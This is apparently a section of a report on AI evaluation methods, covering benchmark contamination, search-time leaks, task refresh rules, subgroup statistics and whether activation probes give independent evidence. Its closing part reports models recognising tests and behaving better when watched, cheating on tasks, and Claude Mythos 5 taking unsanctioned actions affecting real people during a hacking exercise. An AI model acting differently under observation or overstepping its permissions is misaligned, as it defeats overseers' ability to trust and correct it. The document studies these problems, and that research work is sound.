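### Where fresh and fixed scores disagree

In an early test of fresh tasks, Hugh Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k in 2024, a set of over 1,000 new problems designed to match the school math word problems in GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while many frontier models scored only slightly lower.

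Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on fresh tasks from March and April 2025. Five of the models are shown here.

| Model | Verified | Fresh tasks | Drop in points | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 | 62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 | 62% |
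| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 | 82% |

The December DeepSeek model's score fell 6.4 points more than that of Llama-3.3, the reference model. But both models kept 62% of their score, so this difference would be expected if harder tasks reduce every score by the same proportion. None of the models is a clean reference either, because SWE-bench had been public since late 2023.

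The two DeepSeek versions make a better comparison because they are similar in ability. The March version scored 4.5 points higher on Verified but 0.6 points lower on the fresh tasks, so its score dropped 5.1 points more between the two sets. This difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points from variation between runs, which doesn't include the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the fresh set. This is modest evidence that the improvement on Verified came partly from contamination or tuning.

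New issues from familiar projects may not be completely fresh. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best agent solved 22.96% of new issues from projects also in SWE-bench, but only 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally simpler.

Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for difficulty. They assumed that the same percentile of human participants was equally good in both years. Many models did 10–20% better on the 2024 problems than this predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40% better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition. Human contestants get new problems every year, so their scores aren't inflated by having seen the problems before, but a problem that is harder for people may not be harder for a model.

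A private set can show similar gaps. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for AI agents with 149 teams. In the planning part, scores averaged 11.3 points lower on hidden tasks than on public ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams. In the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, but it covered only 13 teams, too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation. The hidden tasks may also have been harder, and many teams tied on the public ones.

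*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. These drops could reflect overfitting, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. If DeepSeek's drop is used to estimate the effect of added difficulty, Kimi's excess drop is only 2.5 points, but DeepSeek may also have overfit to the original tasks.

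The same study has stronger evidence of a leak, and this evidence does not depend on comparing scores. One Terminal-Bench 4.0 task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. During ordinary attempts, a judge model found apparent hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

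Some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduced large parts of test sets. After ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question, it went on to write other questions and answers from the same test that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval, 85% of the science benchmark OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. Counting every leaked item as wrong reduced its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

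The adjustment is severe, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked items anyway. It also misses any leak that the model doesn't reproduce exactly. But because the leaks covered coding, science and mathematics, an evaluator who compared ERNIE's HumanEval and GSM8K scores would have found both inflated by leaks.

### Where they agree

Fresh tasks do not always give lower scores. MathArena now makes new questions every month from recent research papers, and a model's scores on editions from before its release are almost always very consistent with its scores on later ones (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*). If the earlier editions had leaked into training, the model should have done better on them.

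SWE-rebench's early results were also fairly stable. Badertdinov and colleagues tested 13 models on tasks from January 2025 and on tasks from March and April, and the scores of 12 changed by less than 4 points. GPT-4.1's score fell from 31.1% to 26.7%. It came out in April, so its training data could have included the January tasks, but several other models that came out after January showed no such drop.

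This agreement is good evidence against a large leak but not evidence that the tasks are sound, because the same procedure produced both sets.

### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can find test answers online even if they were not in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, a web-searching agent, on six medical benchmarks and used a judge model to find pages that revealed the answer. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On the newer MedXpertQA, the share was under 1%.

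The agent got about 95% of those 507 MedMCQA questions right. Excluding them lowers its score from 87% to about 85%. It scored 72% with web search turned off, so leaked answers explain only a small part of the benefit of searching, unless the judge model missed many leaks.

Wang and colleagues also report that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. That seems too high, because the judge found leaked answers for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The 4 points match the difference between the agent's overall score and its score on questions whose search results included no suspicious websites, but those questions may have been harder.

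Leaks can be common without changing a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical licensing questions from MedQA, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

The leakage rate also depends on where an agent searches. Valyu Deep Research had no leaks on the same 100 questions, possibly because it uses curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

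Nobody can certify in advance that a benchmark is free of this error. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls contamination acquired in this way a property of the run. It counts this as one of at least five types of contamination, only one of which a private test set addresses. Evaluators can reduce this error by blocking internet access. MathArena does so because its answers are in public papers, but it still gives models Python and other mathematical software.

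Cursor, which makes a coding tool, points out that searching may be part of the job a test is meant to measure. In that case, blocking search changes what the test measures. Wang and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same closed collection of sources and publishing each agent's search history, so that others can check which pages it read.

### Linking one task set to the next

New tasks make it hard to compare scores over time unless something links the new tasks to the old ones. On SWE-rebench, Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January 2026 tasks and 58.5% on February's. Between the two rounds, the leaderboard also removed an 80-step limit, dropped worked examples from the prompt and added function names to some tasks.

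A model tested on both sets can be used to compare them. Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 43.8% to 57.4%, so about 14 points of Kimi K2.5's 21-point gain probably came from easier tasks or the new conditions. The other 7 could easily be luck, because with 57 tasks, the choice of tasks gives each score a standard error of about 6 points. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 0.66 points for Kimi K2.5, but that reflects only the variation between repeated runs.

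Averaging the changes of several reference models is better than relying on one. Open-weight models are the most useful because an evaluator can keep an exact copy. The evaluator still has to replace them eventually, since a model that fails every new task gives no information about how hard the tasks are.

Another way to link two test sets is to repeat some items, called anchors. This works even if the old models are no longer available. Suppose model A scored 60% on the first edition of a benchmark and also 60% on its 50 anchors. A year later, model B scores 60% on the new items in the second edition. If B also scores 60% on the anchors, the editions are about equally hard and B is no better than A. If B scores 70% on the anchors, the new items are harder and B is better.

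Leaked anchors can make B look better than A when it isn't. Suppose B is no better than A, but it gets all 10 leaked anchors right, along with 24 of the other 40. Its anchor score is then 34 out of 50, or 68%. The evaluator concludes that the new items are 8 points harder than the old ones and adds 8 points to every model's score on the second edition, including the scores of models that never saw the leaked anchors.

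If only a few anchors leak, B will do unusually well on them compared with other anchors of similar difficulty, and the evaluator can remove them. If all of them leak, the result looks like real progress. A saved copy of an older model provides a separate check. If it scores the same on the anchors and the new items, the new items are probably not harder.

### A refresh rule

For a benchmark of about 500 tasks, an evaluator could replace the set when any of these happens:

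- **Leak.** Models reproduce more than 5% of the tasks, answers or hidden tests without having them in the input. Smaller leaks require replacing only the affected tasks.
- **Excess drop.** The 95% confidence interval for the excess drop is entirely above zero with at least two reference models.
- **Saturation.** The gap between the best and median models is less than 5% of the possible range.
- **Age.** The set reaches a date fixed in advance, even if nothing seems wrong.

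The 5% limit for leaks is a judgement, and a benchmark used to decide whether a model is safe to release may need a stricter one. The right age at which to retire tasks depends on how much money and work new ones require. MathArena retires its monthly editions of final-answer questions after three months. Each edition requires about $100 in model calls and a day of human review, but MathArena still skipped July 2026 for lack of money.

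Some faulty tasks can be repaired instead of replaced. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks, discarded 89 and kept the rest. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work. But if a model has already learned a task's leaked solution, repairing the tests does not undo that.

Educational testers often repeat at least a fifth of a test as anchors, which here would be 100 tasks. If two models each pass about 60% of the anchors and their results on individual tasks correlate at 0.4, the difference between their anchor scores has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 anchors and just under 4 with 200. The anchors should have the same mix of topics and difficulty as the whole set. To measure smaller changes, the evaluator should also run both full sets on several reference models before retiring the old set.

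During this overlap, the harness and grader should stay the same. In August 2026, MathArena changed how it chose questions, which tools models could use and how it graded final answers, so a change in scores that month could have several causes. But Dekoninck and colleagues ran the new grader on old answers and it graded 99.65% of them correctly, so the grader is an unlikely cause.

The evaluator should keep the anchors, answers, hidden tests and next set of tasks private, and publish the construct, some sample tasks and the retired tasks that will not serve as anchors. Outsiders can then look for faults in the test's design. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) recommends putting canary strings, which are unique pieces of text, in published tasks to help detect whether those tasks end up in later training data. Even when tasks are kept private, a model can still recognise that it is being tested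 and behave differently.

Scores also leak information about private tasks. A developer who submits a hundred versions of a model and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck on those particular tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a remedy, the Ladder algorithm, which publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin plus random noise. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so small changes to a model reveal almost nothing about the private tasks.

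## When should results be broken down by subgroup?

A model with a good overall score can still do badly on one language, topic, group of users or level of difficulty. Evaluators look for such weaknesses by scoring slices, which are subsets of the items or users. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solves 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry.

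The average over a whole suite can hide even more. In *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing models in long conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 60.0% over seven benchmarks, but its scores ranged from 33.8% on safety to 89.3% on general conversation.

A low subgroup score can also come from the test rather than the model. The toolkit limited most answers to 1,024 tokens (fragments of words). Four of the nine models scored below 35% on its instruction-following benchmark, and all four reasoned at length before answering. The limit may have cut them off, although a fifth model that also reasoned first, Qwen3-Max, scored 68.6%. Someone would have to read the outputs to check whether the answers were cut off.

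Subgroup results can also expose a faulty batch of items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys and a model would otherwise score 80%. If it fails all 50, its overall score falls only to 76%, which looks unremarkable, but its score on that batch is zero. To see this, the evaluator has to break results down by the items' origin, such as their author, translator or date, as well as by topic.

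Subgroup scores are not extra evidence that the overall score is right, because they use the same items, grader and harness. If a judge model scores every language 5 points too high, the scores for ten languages will be consistent with an overall score that is also 5 points too high. Subgroup scores also share sampling error with the overall score. If a subgroup contains a quarter of the items and all items are equally noisy, its sampling error has a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5 with that of the overall score.

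### When the better model gets the lower score

In this example, model A is better than model B at both easy and hard tasks.

| | Score on easy tasks | Score on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are easy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 20% | 42% |
| Model B | 85% | 25% | 80% | 73% |

B leads by 31 points overall because it mostly faced easy tasks. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

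It can't happen when both models attempt the same items with the same weights. If slice s has weight w_s and the models score a_s and b_s on it, then

A's overall score − B's overall score = sum of w_s (a_s − b_s)

Here every difference in brackets is 5 points, so A leads by 5 points whatever the weights are. If half the tasks were easy, the scores would be 60% and 55%. A model can lose most slices and still win overall if it does much better on a large one, but not if it loses every slice.

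On sites with live voting, such as Chatbot Arena, users write their own requests, so two models may face different mixes of them. A subgroup of requests can then count for more in one model's rating than in the other's. The usual ratings adjust for the strength of a model's opponents but not for the difficulty of the requests.

Subgroup scores and the overall score can favor different models when a harness drops some runs. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. Model A finishes them all and passes 45 easy and 15 hard ones, so it scores 60%. Model B runs out of time on 40 of the hard tasks, and the harness excludes them. B passes 42 easy tasks and 2 of the 10 hard ones it finished, so its reported score is 44 out of 60, or 73%, even though A has the higher pass rate on both easy and hard tasks. Counting the timeouts as failures would give B 44%. That is the right figure if B was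 too slow, but if the test machine was overloaded, the evaluator should rerun the tasks.

The general remedy is to score each slice separately and give the slices the same weights for every model. This works only if the slices capture what differs between the mixes. In the timeout example, equal weights give B 52%, which is correct only if B would have passed a fifth of the tasks it didn't finish, and those were probably the hardest ones.

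### Small slices and many tests

If a model passes 80% of the 50 items in a slice, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 11 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 250 items, so a suite needs about 2,500 to support separate claims about ten languages.

Testing many slices also produces false alarms. If a model is equally good at everything and an evaluator tests 20 slices at the 5% level, on average one slice will look significantly different by chance. If the slices don't overlap, there is a 64% chance of at least one such false alarm. With 50 items in each slice, the worst of the 20 will typically score about 11 points below the average by chance alone.

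The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 slices then needs a p-value below 0.0025, which raises the gap needed on 50 items from 11 points to 17. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real weaknesses.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which

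r-th smallest p-value ≤ q × r / number of tests

where q is the acceptable share, and then flags the first r slices. Suppose the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.05. With q = 5%, the limits for the first three are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so all three slices pass. Bonferroni's correction would keep only one. For a safety evaluation, where missing a weakness may cost more than checking a false alarm, Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice.

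Neither correction changes the measured size of a gap, which tends to be exaggerated in the slices that look worst, so the evaluator should test a flagged slice again on new items. If the model's true score there is 70% instead of 80%, about 140 new items give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A second low score rules out bad luck with the first items, but not a faulty grader or translator if the new items use the same one.

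### Partial pooling

When new items are expensive, an evaluator can get steadier estimates by moving each slice's score towards the overall average. This is partial pooling, and it moves small slices further than large ones. In a simple version,

weight on the slice's own score = τ² / (τ² + v)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across slices and v is the sampling variance of this slice's score. The overall average gets the remaining weight.

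Suppose the overall score is 80%, the standard deviation of true scores across slices (τ) is 4 points, and a model scores 68% on a slice of 50 items. The sampling variance is 5.7², or about 32, so the slice's own score gets a weight of 16/(16 + 32), or one third. The overall score gets the other two thirds, which makes the estimate 76%. The standard error of this estimate is 3.3 points, compared with 5.7 for the slice's own score. With 1,000 items in the slice, the slice's own score would get a weight of 0.91 and the estimate would be 69%.

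*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses this approach to stabilize the score on a task with 200 items, alongside tasks with 10,000 and 20,000. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies it to items with few repeated runs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that compared novices with and without a language model on five biology tasks. The researchers fitted statistical models with and without pooling across tasks, and chose a pooled one because of how well it predicted held-out data.

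Partial pooling assumes that the slices are broadly alike. If 19 slices are European languages and one is Swahili, a real weakness in Swahili will look smaller than it is. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reduces this risk by pooling only related topics within a domain and treating the domains as independent. Publishing the unpooled score is also sensible, especially when a claim depends on the worst slice.

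### Faulty item or real weakness?

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, a method from educational testing, helps distinguish a faulty item from a real weakness. An item shows DIF if it is harder for one group than for another group of the same overall ability. In AI evaluations, the groups are often model families.

A common version is the Mantel–Haenszel test. The evaluator sorts the models into bands by total score, counts right and wrong answers to one item in each band, and calculates

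odds ratio = sum of (A × D / N) / sum of (B × C / N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of models from the family of interest that got the item right and wrong, C and D are the same numbers for all other models, and N is the total. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| | Family, right (A) | Family, wrong (B) | Others, right (C) | Others, wrong (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with low total scores | 2 | 8 | 45 | 45 |
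| Models with high total scores | 45 | 45 | 8 | 2 |

Among low scorers, 20% of the family's models and 50% of the others get the item right. Among high scorers, the rates are 50% and 80%. The odds ratio is 1.8/7.2 = 0.25, so the family's odds of a right answer are a quarter of those of equally able models. Without the bands, the item would look normal, with success rates of 47% for the family and 53% for the others, because most of the family's models are strong.

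If the family were bad at mathematics in general, its total scores on a mathematics benchmark would be low too, and the matching would remove the difference. The cause of a flag is more specific. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a question written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that some models handle better than others. The family could also have a real but narrow weakness that few other items test, so someone has to read the item. If it seems sound, the evaluator can write more items that need the same skill and see whether the family fails those too.

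The method can't find every fault. A wrong answer key that makes an item harder for all models equally produces no DIF. If most items are unfair to a model family, its total scores will be too low, so the few fair items will look suspiciously easy for it.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is also hard to measure for a single model. If models with similar total scores pass each of 500 items 90% of the time, any one of them will fail about 50, and most of those failures are not evidence of DIF. Testing a batch of items together works better. On 50 of these items, the model should fail about 5, give or take 2, so 15 failures would need an explanation.

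The total score used for matching has to measure a single ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. With one score for the whole benchmark, 13 items showed DIF. When the researchers scored three kinds of item separately, only one item did. The two companies' models seem to differ in how they handle whole types of request, and the single score made those differences look like faults in individual items.

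### Items that change in translation

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used DIF to compare translations of the same items. They ran about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters each on school mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and general knowledge questions in seven (Global MMLU). To allow for some languages being harder overall, they matched each language to English on the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least. They then tested the remaining items for DIF, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

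On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge items were significantly harder or easier than in English. The chance of answering these items correctly shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular items, which translators could redo or remove, rather than from whole languages.

The language matters too, since the share of affected knowledge items ranged from 21% to 69% across languages, with Swahili the highest. Even a perfectly translated item may be unusually hard in Swahili if it depends on a word that is rare in models' training data. Whether the cause is translation errors or rare words, a low Swahili score can't be treated as a measure of general Swahili skill until someone has checked the flagged items.

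### Close rankings depend on the items

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between five model families on five benchmarks. They split the accounts that had uploaded the models in half, used the models from one half to find the items with the least DIF, and then rescored the models from the other half on those items alone.

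The overall rankings hardly changed. But among pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31–47% changed order on four of the benchmarks. On random sets of items with the same size and a similar mix of topics and difficulty, only 11–25% changed order. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third of close pairs changed order in both cases.

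The DIF partly replicated on new models. Of the 20% of items with the most DIF in one half, 31–39% were also in the top 20% in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. But no family benefited on every benchmark, and two language models that compared 250 of these items with similar ones found no consistent difference in content. Zheng and Yang therefore don't call the items unfair or recommend removing them. Their result is a good reason to ignore leads of less than a point between model families.

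### Slices chosen beforehand and slices found by algorithm

An evaluator who wants to claim that a model works for certain groups should choose those groups, or slices, before seeing any results. This limits the number of statistical tests to correct for and lets the evaluator collect enough items for each slice. If nobody has labelled which items belong to a slice, software can reduce the labelling needed. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose which errors a person should label. On several slices of a test for recognising toxic comments, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the labels.

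Subgroups chosen beforehand miss weaknesses that nobody thought of, and several recent systems search for these weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues' EvalTree uses a language model to describe the skill each item needs. It then groups similar descriptions into a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones, and reports the groups on which the evaluated model scores significantly below a chosen threshold. It doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests.

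Its findings mostly held on new items. Models generally scored below the threshold on held-out items from the weak groups and on matching items from other benchmarks. Training a model on synthetic problems aimed at its weak groups raised its MATH score 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics problems. However, a model can score below the threshold on a group because the items are hard for every model, so the evaluator should compare the result with other models' scores.

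A model's apparent weakness in one subgroup can come from the graders. Zeng and colleagues ranked 64 models on separate groups of Chatbot Arena requests. In a group about sensitive and ethical communication, the small models Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B ranked far above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of these requests were toxic, and the voters who graded the responses tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

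*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searched 80 million words of text for contexts in which one model predicts words better than another. It then tested eight of the resulting predictions about Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on 500 new texts written by each model. One was that Llama would use more tabs. Six held at the 5% level. All six survive a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for eight tests, and three survive a Bonferroni correction.

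Other systems map failures on a larger scale. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into a common set of types. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions to find more failures, then groups the failures into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86), which its developers interpret as a sign that those models have more varied weaknesses. But a clustering algorithm may find more clusters because it has more failures to sort.

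Such systems are hard to evaluate because, as *HiBug2* (2025) points out, error slices have no ground truth and two people may define them very differently. Researchers sometimes get around this by using data with known slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) did so with 886 sets of images, finding slices on one part of the data and scoring them on another.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces JANUS, a procedure for checking proposed slices. JANUS compares each slice's error rate with the error rate on all other items, then shuffles the slice labels to estimate how large a gap chance could produce. A slice that passes this test must also show a gap of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on held-out items.

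JANUS was tested on Claude Haiku 4.5. One test used 160 questions about linked tables, some of which were designed to require more lookups than others. The model answered 65% of the questions with more lookups incorrectly, compared with 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed six slices, five of which reflected the extra lookups. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2.

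A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows what can happen without such checks. Of 34 candidate slices, 20 had a gap of at least 10 points, but only one of these gaps was significant before any correction. In that slice, the error rate was 36 points lower on texts with many names, but the gap shrank to 5 points on the held-out items.

The added complexity of JANUS brought no clear benefit. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction followed by the same held-out check confirmed the same slices. In shuffled LongBench data with no real patterns, this simpler method reported a false pattern 1.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for JANUS.

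Finding no weak slices in a small audit is weak evidence that none exist. In simulated audits of 115 to 160 items, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points. For a single slice chosen beforehand, an ordinary test would have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference with about 170 items inside the slice and 170 outside.

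## Does looking inside a model give independent evidence?

Benchmarks, judges, fresh tasks and slices all score what a model does, so they can all be wrong in the same way. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with ordinary users, whoever wrote the tasks or graded the answers. Measurements of the model's internal computation might avoid this error, because they don't rely only on its visible behaviour.

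Suppose five safety benchmarks come from different teams and use different graders. Each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The model's reaction to being tested adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, and this error is the same on all five. The error correlation is then 16/25 = 0.64, so the five benchmarks give only as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and their average has an error of √(16 + 9/5) = 4.2 points. Adding ten more benchmarks of the same kind would reduce this to 4.1. Adding one internal measure of the same quantity instead, with an independent error of 5 points, would reduce it to 3.2, even though that measure is only as accurate as a single benchmark. The gain depends on the internal measure's error being independent of the benchmarks' errors.

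### How often models recognise a test

Many models mention tests in their written reasoning. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned tests at the highest rate Apollo had seen, and it named Apollo and METR in its reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

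According to the system card, a report that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025), Anthropic didn't publish the full results of one test suite because the model often said that it was in a test. The scenarios tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. They were many variants of only three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model usually recognised them even when it didn't say so.

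A model's silence about being tested is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. It scored the answers by AUROC (another name for AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

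This measure has errors of its own. All the models tended to rate real conversations with Claude as more realistic than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model in the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, when it should have accounted for none. The wording of the question also changed the answers. On some coding tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never called the transcript a test when asked about the user's motivation, but usually did when asked about the transcript's origin. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly.

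Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in a model's internals. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes significant awareness of tests and graders that the model did not always put into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, had high internal scores for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

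A transcript gets a high score only if the awareness seems to affect one of the model's choices, so the model may have recognised more than 43% of the tests. cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. An evaluator needs that information to correct a safety score.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The line might also have worked as a warning not to cheat,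 so models that find out about a test for themselves may behave differently.

Other evidence comes from changing a model's internal state. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cooperated more with harmful requests when Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests. This suggests that its normal score was somewhat too good. The suppression had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, and the altered model still behaved better than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

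Anthropic, however, found only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their output mentioned being in a test, and another by Nayan and colleagues, which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of test awareness therefore doesn't imply a large error in the score.

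The error can also go in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects a grader to be watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. In the internal analysis of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes cases where the model seemed to think a situation was a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

More behavioural tests may not show whether a model's behaviour improved because of better training or greater awareness of the evaluation, since both explanations predict good behaviour in a recognisable test. A dispute from October 2026 is an example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had run with internet access, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9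 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of the two explanations is correct.

### How the internal measures work

A language model converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, which it revises at every layer. These numbers are its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations at one layer and estimates whether some property is present:

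p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and w·a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the rest.

Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a probe for test awareness has weights (1.0, 0.5, −0.3) and bias b = 0.2, and the activations are (2, −1, 1). Then w·a + b = 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4, so p is about 0.80.

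If half the training examples were tests and the probe is well calibrated, a reading of 80% means that about 80% of the examples with that reading were tests, or odds of 4 to 1. It doesn't measure how sure the model is that it is in a test. In ordinary use, where perhaps only 1 conversation in 20 resembles a test, the same reading would give odds of 4 × 1/19, or a probability of about 17%. Someone who kept the threshold from training would get many false alarms.

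Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a simpler probe on six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then calculated

v = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "evaluator")

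and scored any new prompt by how far its activations pointed in the direction of v. With this sign convention, a high score means that the prompt looks like real use and a low score means that it looks like a test.

Sparse autoencoders, which the Qwen team used to compare benchmarks, find features in activations without labelled examples. A person or language model then names each feature from the text that activates it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate.

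Steering changes the activations instead of only measuring them:

new activations = a + α × c

where c is the direction of interest, scaled to the usual size of the activations, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. The researcher then compares the model's behaviour with and without the change.

### How internal measures can share behavioural errors

A probe can inherit mistakes from its labels. Suppose a judge model labels answers as honest or deceptive, but always labels a lie as honest if it comes with a fake reference. A probe trained on these labels learns to make the same mistake. It will then agree with the judge on new lies of this kind, and the agreement will look like independent evidence from inside the model. Random labelling mistakes do less harm, because they don't teach the probe a consistent error.

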